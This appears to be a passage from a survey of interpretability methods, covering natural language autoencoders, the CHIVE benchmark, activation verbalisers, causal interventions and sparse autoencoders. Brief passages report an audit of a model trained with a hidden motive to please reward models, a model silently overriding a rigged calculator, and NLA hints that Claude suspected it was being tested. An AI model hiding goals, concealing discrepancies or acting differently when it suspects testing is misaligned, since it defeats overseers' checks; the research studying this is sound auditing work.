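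An NLA could in principle encode information in its descriptions in ways unrelated to the ordinary meaning of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. But a false statement can carry information too. A description that says a text mentions a particular Korean king can help the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean history, even if the king doesn't appear in it.

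The researchers found many errors like this. They had a language model extract the claims about a text from an NLA's output and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

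The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that it grows under the usual training on three families of open models. They slow the growth by using a reconstructor that models the whole range of activations that fit a description, not just one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing made checkable claims more accurate by rewarding verifiably true ones near the end of training. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

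All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can read. Auditors mostly want to know what the model plans or suspects, which they can't look up. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) comes a little closer to testing such claims by using artificial stories built from a template, so the exact contents of each activation can be calculated. But it does not test whether the descriptions are right about what the model goes on to compute.

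### The audit and four unplanted behaviours

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a planted fact. They gave an AI agent the model that Marks and others had trained to please reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an agent with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, the agent succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

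This is real uplift, but it depended on a choice of layer that an ordinary auditor could not have made so well. The researchers already knew the answer, and they trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth they used for their other Claude NLAs, mentioned the model's specific biases but not reward models.

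They also describe four behaviours that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the text contained any plausible cue, such as the word "vodka". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they found such data when they searched.

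In the second case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the calculator, and a separate method for tracing the influence of features supported this. In the third case, the descriptions suggested that Claude had chosen the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the second line of a couplet, which matched an earlier finding on another model. In the fourth, Claude kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem although its working gave 24. The proposed cause, which the researchers had suspected before they used an NLA, was that Claude had memorised the problem with a wrong answer.

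The language case is the best evidence of the four. The verbaliser received one activation at a time, from points before the model had written any Russian, so it could not have based its description on the response. That supports the claim that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The claim that mismatched training data caused the behaviour needed separate evidence, and finding that data provided some.

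### CHIVE

Four published cases can't show how often a tool helps. In *Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong and two co-authors introduce a procedure called CHIVE that collects natural behaviours by the thousand. It has four stages:

1. *Sample.* The target model writes 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a response shows the behaviour.
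3. *Investigate.* An AI agent tests possible causes by making roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and sampling 30 new responses after each. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

The wording of the question stays fixed from the second stage onwards, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its results. This has some of the benefits of registering a hypothesis in advance.

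In one investigation, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code. The code contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

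The agent's other experiments narrow down the cause. Gemma still made the mistake about 57% of the time when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", but only about 10% of the time when they were named "multiplier" and "offset". Adding a code comment that explained what the parameters did left the rate at 73%. Showing Gemma the function without the surrounding code also made little difference. Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

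The researchers evaluate tools against the measured results of the edits rather than the agent's explanation, which might be wrong or incomplete. Each *counterfactual claim* is that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers leave out edits with results in between, which is sensible because, with 30 responses in each batch, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of about 13 points.

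The false claims are hard to dismiss, since each comes from a hypothesis the agent thought worth testing. For Gemma, the researchers began with 4,433 claims. They removed those with vague causes, results that did not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. They also balanced the true and false claims, leaving 1,294.

### No uplift from three tools

A language model, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. One version works from the conversation alone, while the others also get up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure how well the predictor ranks true claims above false ones. Random guessing would give 0.5.

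| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. When the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of words examined, Opus 4.8's score differed from the baseline by between −0.012 and +0.004, and chance could explain every difference. They also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The result was the same for a second target model, for a target that reasons in writing before it answers, and for the full set of 4,433 claims.

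The predictor, Opus, made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. Opus had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change this recommendation if reminded that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign of the distinction between models that can generate text and models that can't, so Opus lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma kept its recommendation, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

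In another case, the NLA's descriptions were on the right theme but misled Opus about the cause of Gemma's behaviour. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of the name itself and that changing the default would make no difference. Opus lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default removed the behaviour.

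Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When the NLA changed Opus's answer, the change was usually towards "no effect". Accuracy on the true claims fell from 73% to 63%, and accuracy on the false ones rose from 74% to 81%.

The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they seem to lack the connection between the two that the predictor needs. When a language model searched the descriptions for an explicit statement that one caused the other, it found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching every word of the transcript, not just the ones Opus had picked, raised this to only 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

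This also helps explain why the same tools can do well on planted facts, which often leave traces that are out of place in the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake about randomNum was visible in the prompt, but it was hard to tell which of the prompt's many details mattered.

### How far the null result reaches

The researchers say their result doesn't apply to methods that work by intervention, because the predictors could read activations but not change anything. They ruled out changes because editing the prompt would simply run the experiment, and changing an activation would come close to it. They also don't know how high a perfect reader of activations could score, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit.

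Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done on another input. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge tried to tell from an NLA's description whether the square had misled it or whether it would have been wrong anyway. Performance improved during the first 100 steps of training but not after that, even with better NLA designs. If the activations lack information about what Qwen would have done without the square, no verbaliser could report it.

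The third limit is that CHIVE is a proxy. Anyone who can run Gemma can test the effect of renaming the parameters without an NLA, but auditors most want such tools where no experiment settles the matter. For instance, Anthropic reports that in a test of destructive coding, NLA descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so. Such measurements fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as we would expect if Claude had this suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measurements would also fall if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looked.

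*Would this change your answer?* treats failure on the checkable cases as a bad sign for the uncheckable ones. This seems fair when both involve questions about causes, such as whether Claude behaved well because it suspected a test. It is less clear when the question is only whether Claude suspected a test, because a verbaliser could correctly report what a model represents and still be useless for questions about causes.

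### Whose knowledge a verbaliser reports

Even a correct description may not come from the target model, because the verbaliser that writes it is a language model with its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and co-authors ask how much of a verbaliser's output is *privileged*, meaning that someone could learn it from the target's activations but not by prompting the target. They test two methods, including LIT, which uses the training approach that Karvonen and colleagues later extended into activation oracles.

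On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% when it read the activations of the model Llama. An ordinary copy of Llama that read only the text also averaged 64%. Li and co-authors then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the tasks, Llama answered about as well from this reconstruction as LIT did from the activations. LIT might therefore be recovering the question and answering it from its own knowledge.

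The researchers separated the two sources by training the target on biographies of invented people. When each person's details matched the associations of their name, LIT named the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the details were wholly made up, LIT scored 0% on all six kinds of question. Most of the 72% seems to have come from the verbaliser's own associations with the names.

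They also ran what was in effect a null control. They taught made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target, so the target's activations could not contain the answers. LIT did no worse in this condition. Its average accuracy across the six kinds of question was 27%, compared with 24% when both models had learned such facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for part of both figures.

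These results are about older methods, and an NLA might do better because its verbaliser is given a single activation and no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this leaves the verbaliser less room to add its own inferences, although they accept that it still could. Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that the verbaliser reads privileged information. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing such questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the essay.

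However, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than either. An investigator who wanted to know the writer's native language wouldn't need the NLA. She might still need it to show that Qwen itself represents the writer's native language.

A model might also have privileged access to itself. CHIVE tested this by training Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour and training a Llama model on the same data about Qwen, then repeating the experiment with the roles reversed. In both cases, the other model predicted as well as the model predicting itself. Earlier studies on narrower tasks had mixed results.

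### Could someone have guessed the cause?

Defenders of verbalisers can reply that CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, which investigators then check by other means. *Would this change your answer?* addresses this objection with a second test. The researchers described each of the four behaviours from the NLA paper without mentioning its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best hypotheses. They did this ten times with each model. The table shows how many times out of ten the cause from the NLA paper came first, or among the first three.

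| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning the rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

A rival method that needs only a one-paragraph description could therefore have produced all of these hypotheses about the causes, so none of them was novel by Musgrave's definition.

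The poetry case should probably count for little unless someone checks the two models' training cutoffs, which *Would this change your answer?* doesn't give. Both models finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they can't have memorised it. But Lindsey and others had reported in 2025 that a Claude model plans its rhymes, and a model trained on text from later that year might already have known the answer. Opus 4.5 put planning first 7 times and Opus 4.1 only twice. Greater skill doesn't obviously explain this gap, since Opus 4.5 did no better on the other three behaviours and worse on two of them.

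The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes. They left the causes out, but the details of each behaviour they chose to mention may have pointed towards the answer. An investigator who sees a strange transcript for the first time has to choose the relevant details without help.

More importantly, Opus 4.1 only guessed at the cause. It listed five hypotheses each time, with nothing to show which was true. Mismatched training data became a credible explanation of the Russian answers only when the researchers found the data. The NLA's descriptions may have given them a better reason to look for it than a guess alone would have, but it is hard to judge how much better, because the verbaliser learned to write by imitating Claude's guesses. If the verbaliser and Opus 4.1 suggest the same cause, that may be only because they guess alike.

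### Generating hypotheses or choosing between them

The CHIVE researchers expect that a leading model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation of a strange behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, explanations are easy to generate, and investigators need help choosing between them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a reasonable reply for some kinds of work. They say that auditors of a new model often begin with vague ideas, and that it is hard to imagine why anyone would have thought to ask whether the model took the user to be Russian. An unprompted answer is also better evidence than one that agrees with a leading question. The CHIVE researchers accept that tools can be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts, where nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to describe, and for models with planted quirks.

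The time and money needed to test a hypothesis also matter. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars, so if the cause lies in the prompt, an investigator can afford to try many hypotheses in any order. Searching a company's training data for a suspected fault may take much longer, so a tool that ranks the right hypothesis near the top could save a lot of work, even if it doesn't prove that hypothesis.

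Current NLA descriptions are a weak means of choosing between possible causes, though. Suppose an investigator has 20 possible causes and gives each a probability of 5%. She then finds a hint in the descriptions that supports one of them. In the CHIVE data, such hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the hint multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and raises the probability to about 8%. She could have got much of that small gain by reading the transcript.

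## Interventions: predicting what a change inside the network will do

CHIVE let its predictors read Gemma's activations but not change them. An investigator who can change them can test a claim about a network more directly. Suppose she thinks a network uses one of its units to recognise dogs. If she is right, setting that unit to zero while the network processes a photograph of a labrador should lower the network's scores for dog breeds and leave its score for "pool table" about the same.

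A probe would be a weaker test, since it could detect "dog" in the unit even if nothing later in the network depended on that unit. The intervention is riskier, in Popper's sense, because she specifies in advance which outputs will change, in which direction, and which will stay the same. Most rival accounts of the unit give no reason to expect that pattern.

### Ablation, patching and interchange

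Suppose a small network (an invented one) adds three numbers a, b and c. It has three units,

u₁ = a + b, u₂ = c, u₃ = a + b,

and its output is u₁ + u₂ + 0 × u₃. On the inputs 2, 3 and 4 the units are 5, 4 and 5, and the output is 9. A probe could read a + b perfectly from either u₁ or u₃, although u₃ affects nothing.

*Ablation* removes a part of the network, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Setting u₁ to zero changes the output from 9 to 4, while setting u₃ to zero leaves it at 9, so the network uses u₁ and not u₃. In a large network, though, a unit may never be zero in normal use, and the change in output may only show that later layers don't work properly on unusual inputs.

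*Activation patching* avoids this by using a value from another run. The investigator runs the network on a source input, say 1, 6 and 8, where u₁ is 7. Then she runs it on the base input, 2, 3 and 4, but holds u₁ at 7. The output is 7 + 4 = 11.

An *interchange intervention* is a patch whose result the investigator predicts in advance. She writes down an algorithm and says where the network stores each intermediate value. Suppose she proposes that the network computes S = a + b, stores it in u₁, and then adds c. If the base input (a, b, c) is (2, 3, 4) and the source input is (1, 6, 8), copying u₁ from the source run into the base run should give 1 + 6 + 4 = 11. If u₁ stored b + c instead, the output would be 2 + 14 = 16, and if it stored only a, the output would be 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. The patched network outputs 11, which rules out both alternatives.

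She can also predict when a patch won't change the output. The source 4, 1 and 9 differs from the base in every input, but S is again 5, so patching u₁ from it should leave the output at 9. Researchers repeat this test over many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's predictions.

### The Othello network

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the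 time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Li and colleagues asked whether the model keeps track of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained model. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the natural worry that the probe may have computed the board itself. The comparison with the untrained model partly answers this worry, because the same kind of probe couldn't work out the board from random activations. But the probe could still have finished a calculation that the trained model had only started.

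The intervention tested whether the model uses the board. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the model's top N predictions and counted every wrong or missing move. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors. Its predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors on the same altered boards. On another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

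Li and colleagues concluded that the model's encoding of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding by labelling each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of by colour. With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for colours. The earlier failure makes sense because black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a single direction for "black" would need opposite meanings on alternate moves.

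The linear code also made editing easier. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, by adding the "empty" direction. This gave an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 with no edit.

One prediction by Nanda and colleagues failed. If the model works out legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. They suggested that the model also has a simpler method for late positions, where most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors, so the model must still have relied partly on the board.

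These results support different hypotheses, and not all of them were use-novel.

| Result | Hypothesis | Use-novel? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves change to fit the edited board | The model uses the board to choose moves | Yes, since the researchers fitted the probe to boards and not to edited moves |
| Linear probes fail on colours | The code is nonlinear | No, since the failure suggested the hypothesis |
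| Linear probes succeed on "mine" and "yours" | The code is linear | Only in part, since the researchers chose these labels after colours had failed |
| Adding the "empty" direction erases a disc | The same | Yes, and it was a new kind of edit |
| Moves appear before the board late in the game | The model has a second method | No, since the researchers proposed the method to explain this |

Li and colleagues edited five layers because that gave the best score on the same positions they report, which may have slightly improved the first result. But they had only a few layers to choose from, so this could hardly explain a fall from 2.68 errors to 0.12. The unreachable positions are particularly good evidence because the model can't have memorised which moves follow them.

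Editing several layers affects what the result means. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and only repeated edits made the change last. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer still had some effect, and suggests that many layers both build the board and read from it. If so, the board is not stored in one layer for later layers to read from.

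Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models trained on more than one version of the rules. Even when the probes for two versions were only moderately similar, the probe for one could edit boards in the other about as well as that version's own probe, which comparing the probes alone would not have shown.

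### When the map does the work

The Othello researchers fitted their probes to boards and then checked the moves. *Distributed alignment search* instead uses the results of interventions to do the fitting. The investigator proposes an algorithm, and the method learns a map that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates and reserves some of them for each intermediate value in the algorithm. To intervene, it swaps those coordinates between two runs and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. The matches on the training examples are therefore accommodated, even though each one comes from an intervention.

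Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect match always exists if the map can take any form. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's intermediate values.
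5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches any network, because the map can act as a lookup table. A swap combines some coordinates from the source with the rest from the base. Every input produces a distinct activation, so those coordinates can identify both inputs. Most combinations never occur in an ordinary run, so the map can convert each one into any activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be able to produce every output.

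Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be learned from a limited number of examples, which the theorem doesn't show. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to pick one. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia models almost perfectly. It also matched small trained models that can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models because they don't meet its last assumption. On a simpler task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, the most flexible map scored over 80% on randomly initialised networks.

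In practice, however, one of the three algorithms for the equality task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. More importantly, the map for the name task did well on new sentences with familiar names but badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. An ordinary held-out test was therefore not enough to reveal this failure.

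In Worrall's terms, the claim that the network runs a given algorithm is the core, and the map is a free parameter fixed by the interventions. If the map is flexible enough to match the algorithm to an untrained network, a match gives no reason to believe the core. Even a rotation of 16 activations has 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 adjustable numbers, and a nonlinear map can have far more. The Akaike score would penalize each of them, but Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

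One response is to allow only linear maps. In the name task, a linear map came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. But an investigator who does this has to assume that the network stores the relevant values linearly, so her results can't support that assumption. If it is false, she may miss what the network does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that stores such a value nonlinearly, so the restriction may do little harm. The Othello case also suggests that a representation can look nonlinear because the investigator chose the wrong labels.

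### Misleading directions

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network that copies a number x. Its three units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit does not affect the output. The second is always 0 in an ordinary run, so it contributes nothing.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source is 5. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as we would expect. If we instead patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0), we move the base activation along that direction until its component there matches the source's. This turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect, although neither of the first two units carries x to the output in an ordinary run. The first unit's activation differs between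 the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which can change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on a name task like the one above. They measured how much a patch narrowed the gap between the right and wrong names' scores. In one layer, patching the direction that training had found reduced the gap by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer made the right name slightly more likely, which is not what we would expect if the layer normally carried the information. A direction in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds to, reduced the gap by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

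Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third unit is the obvious place where the network stores x, but part of that unit's direction lies in the space that can't affect the output. When Wu and colleagues patched only the rest, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count the third unit as an illusion. They add that the 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A measure based on the gap can mislead, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 closes half the gap without changing any answer.

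Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say the labels in their small network are artificial, because rotating its coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They also defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three parts that each close half the gap could together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues seem right that the removal test is unreliable by itself. But the result for the whole layer is harder to dismiss, even though two contributions within the layer could in principle cancel out. The two sides also disagree about what a patch shows. The one-direction patch pushes GPT-2 towards the other name, but it doesn't follow that GPT-2 ordinarily uses that direction to choose between the names.

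Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise when one direction separates the inputs and another steers the output, because a linear map can join the two, even if no units are silent or disconnected. As a deliberately absurd example, they looked for a feature in Pythia-1B that makes a verb plural when its subject is female, as in "the woman next to the counter are". English has no such rule, but they found a map whose swaps changed the verb as if it did.

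A researcher might have believed their other example. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether it has to carry a one. If so, replacing this with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a feature, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that worked. However, when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Addition in Llama therefore seems to depend very little on this "carry" feature, although other parts of the model might have made up for the loss.

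### Many circuits for one behaviour

A perfect match can also fail to identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

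Interchange interventions didn't single out one explanation of the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate their steps in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each value.

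The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four. This suggests that the problem arises partly because XOR is such a simple task. A language model has to compute much more with its units, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show that it does.

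They also ask whether it matters that there are 85 circuits. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any of the 85 circuits might do. An investigator could fairly say that her circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but to report it as *the* circuit for the task, she would need further evidence that the network computes the behaviour in that way and no other.

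### What a part does

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part is causally relevant and showing its causal role. Ablating u₁ in the adding network showed that it matters, but only the interchange intervention showed that it holds a + b. In real systems, even causal relevance can be hard to establish. When neuroscientists temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Suddenly silencing the region also disturbs other circuits, so the disrupted song doesn't show what the region itself contributes.

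In language models, by contrast, an attention head (a component that moves information between words) may be important even if ablating it has only a small effect. Later components can partly compensate for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and working out what would follow from it. In their example from mice, both halves of a brain region are active before a planned movement. Activity recovered quickly after researchers silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Either result alone would have shown only that the activity depends on the region. Together, they indicate that each half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

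The same approach could help with the dog detector. Ablating the unit would lower the scores for dog breeds whether it detects dogs, long muzzles or grass. Patching in its value from a photograph of a pug on a sofa would be more informative, because the scores should stay high if the unit detects dogs but fall if it detects long muzzles or grass.

### What to fix before the test

For a test of whether Llama uses a "carry" feature to count as a prediction, the investigator should write down four things before looking at any test results.

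A researcher should first report her mapping, including the layer, the directions, and the kind of map she allowed in her search. If she tried twenty layers, she should say so. She should also run the same search on an untrained model as a null control.

She then needs to predict an effect specific enough that the test could prove her wrong. For example, she could predict that replacing a carry with no carry will lower the answer by exactly 10. Predicting only that the answer will change would be too weak, since almost any damage to the model could change it.

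Predictions of no effect are easier to forget. Swapping the feature between two sums that both need a carry should change nothing, and no swap should alter the last digit. Deleting the feature should make Llama worse at sums with a carry but not at other sums. This deletion prediction is worth making because the feature in *Parasite Features* passed the swapping test and then did badly on deletion. A genuine feature could still fail it if other parts of the model compensate.

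Finally, she should reserve test inputs that differ in kind from the ones she used to find the map. For the name task, this meant new names as well as new sentences. For addition, she might hold out certain pairs of final digits, so that a map that had only stored which pairs need a carry would have no entry for them.

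## Unexpected findings in working research

Many interpretability reports begin when a researcher looks inside a model and notices something she had not predicted, unlike a test of a "carry" feature, where she knows what she is looking for. Four facts help us judge such a report: what the researcher expected, what the tool returned, which later test wasn't used to form the claim, and whether a method that takes less work would have found the same thing.

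### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

SAEs have had discouraging benchmark results but have also led to striking discoveries. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of task. In the first, the concept is an input, as when a researcher names "basketball player" and wants to detect it in a text or steer a model towards it. In the second, the concept is an output, as when she asks which concepts predict clicks on a headline and the SAE supplies candidates. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are weak at the first kind and strong at the second. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers her question. She may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

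The discouraging evidence comes mainly from two large comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran 113 detection tasks. For each task they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set with SAE classifiers added. SAE classifiers were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them didn't help when examples were scarce or unbalanced either. One SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 in French sentences.

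*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering for 500 concepts on two versions of Gemma. It measured detection by AUROC. For steering, a language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the three judgements gave an overall score from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
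| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Each concept came from the label of an SAE feature, so each had a feature that was supposed to represent it. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Much of the failure at detection therefore seems to come from the feature labels rather than the features themselves.

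Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better steering by changing the features' labels. They matched features to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the intervention strength for each feature. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though prompting remained better. But they kept only the best-matching feature-tag pairs, so their result covers only an SAE's best features and doesn't measure its performance on a concept someone else has chosen.

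Peng and colleagues sensibly attribute the poor detection results to lost information. An SAE's features carry less information than the activations they approximate, so a classifier that reads the activations directly has more to use. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to economic research, accepts the distinction and argues that most criticisms of SAEs are compatible with it.

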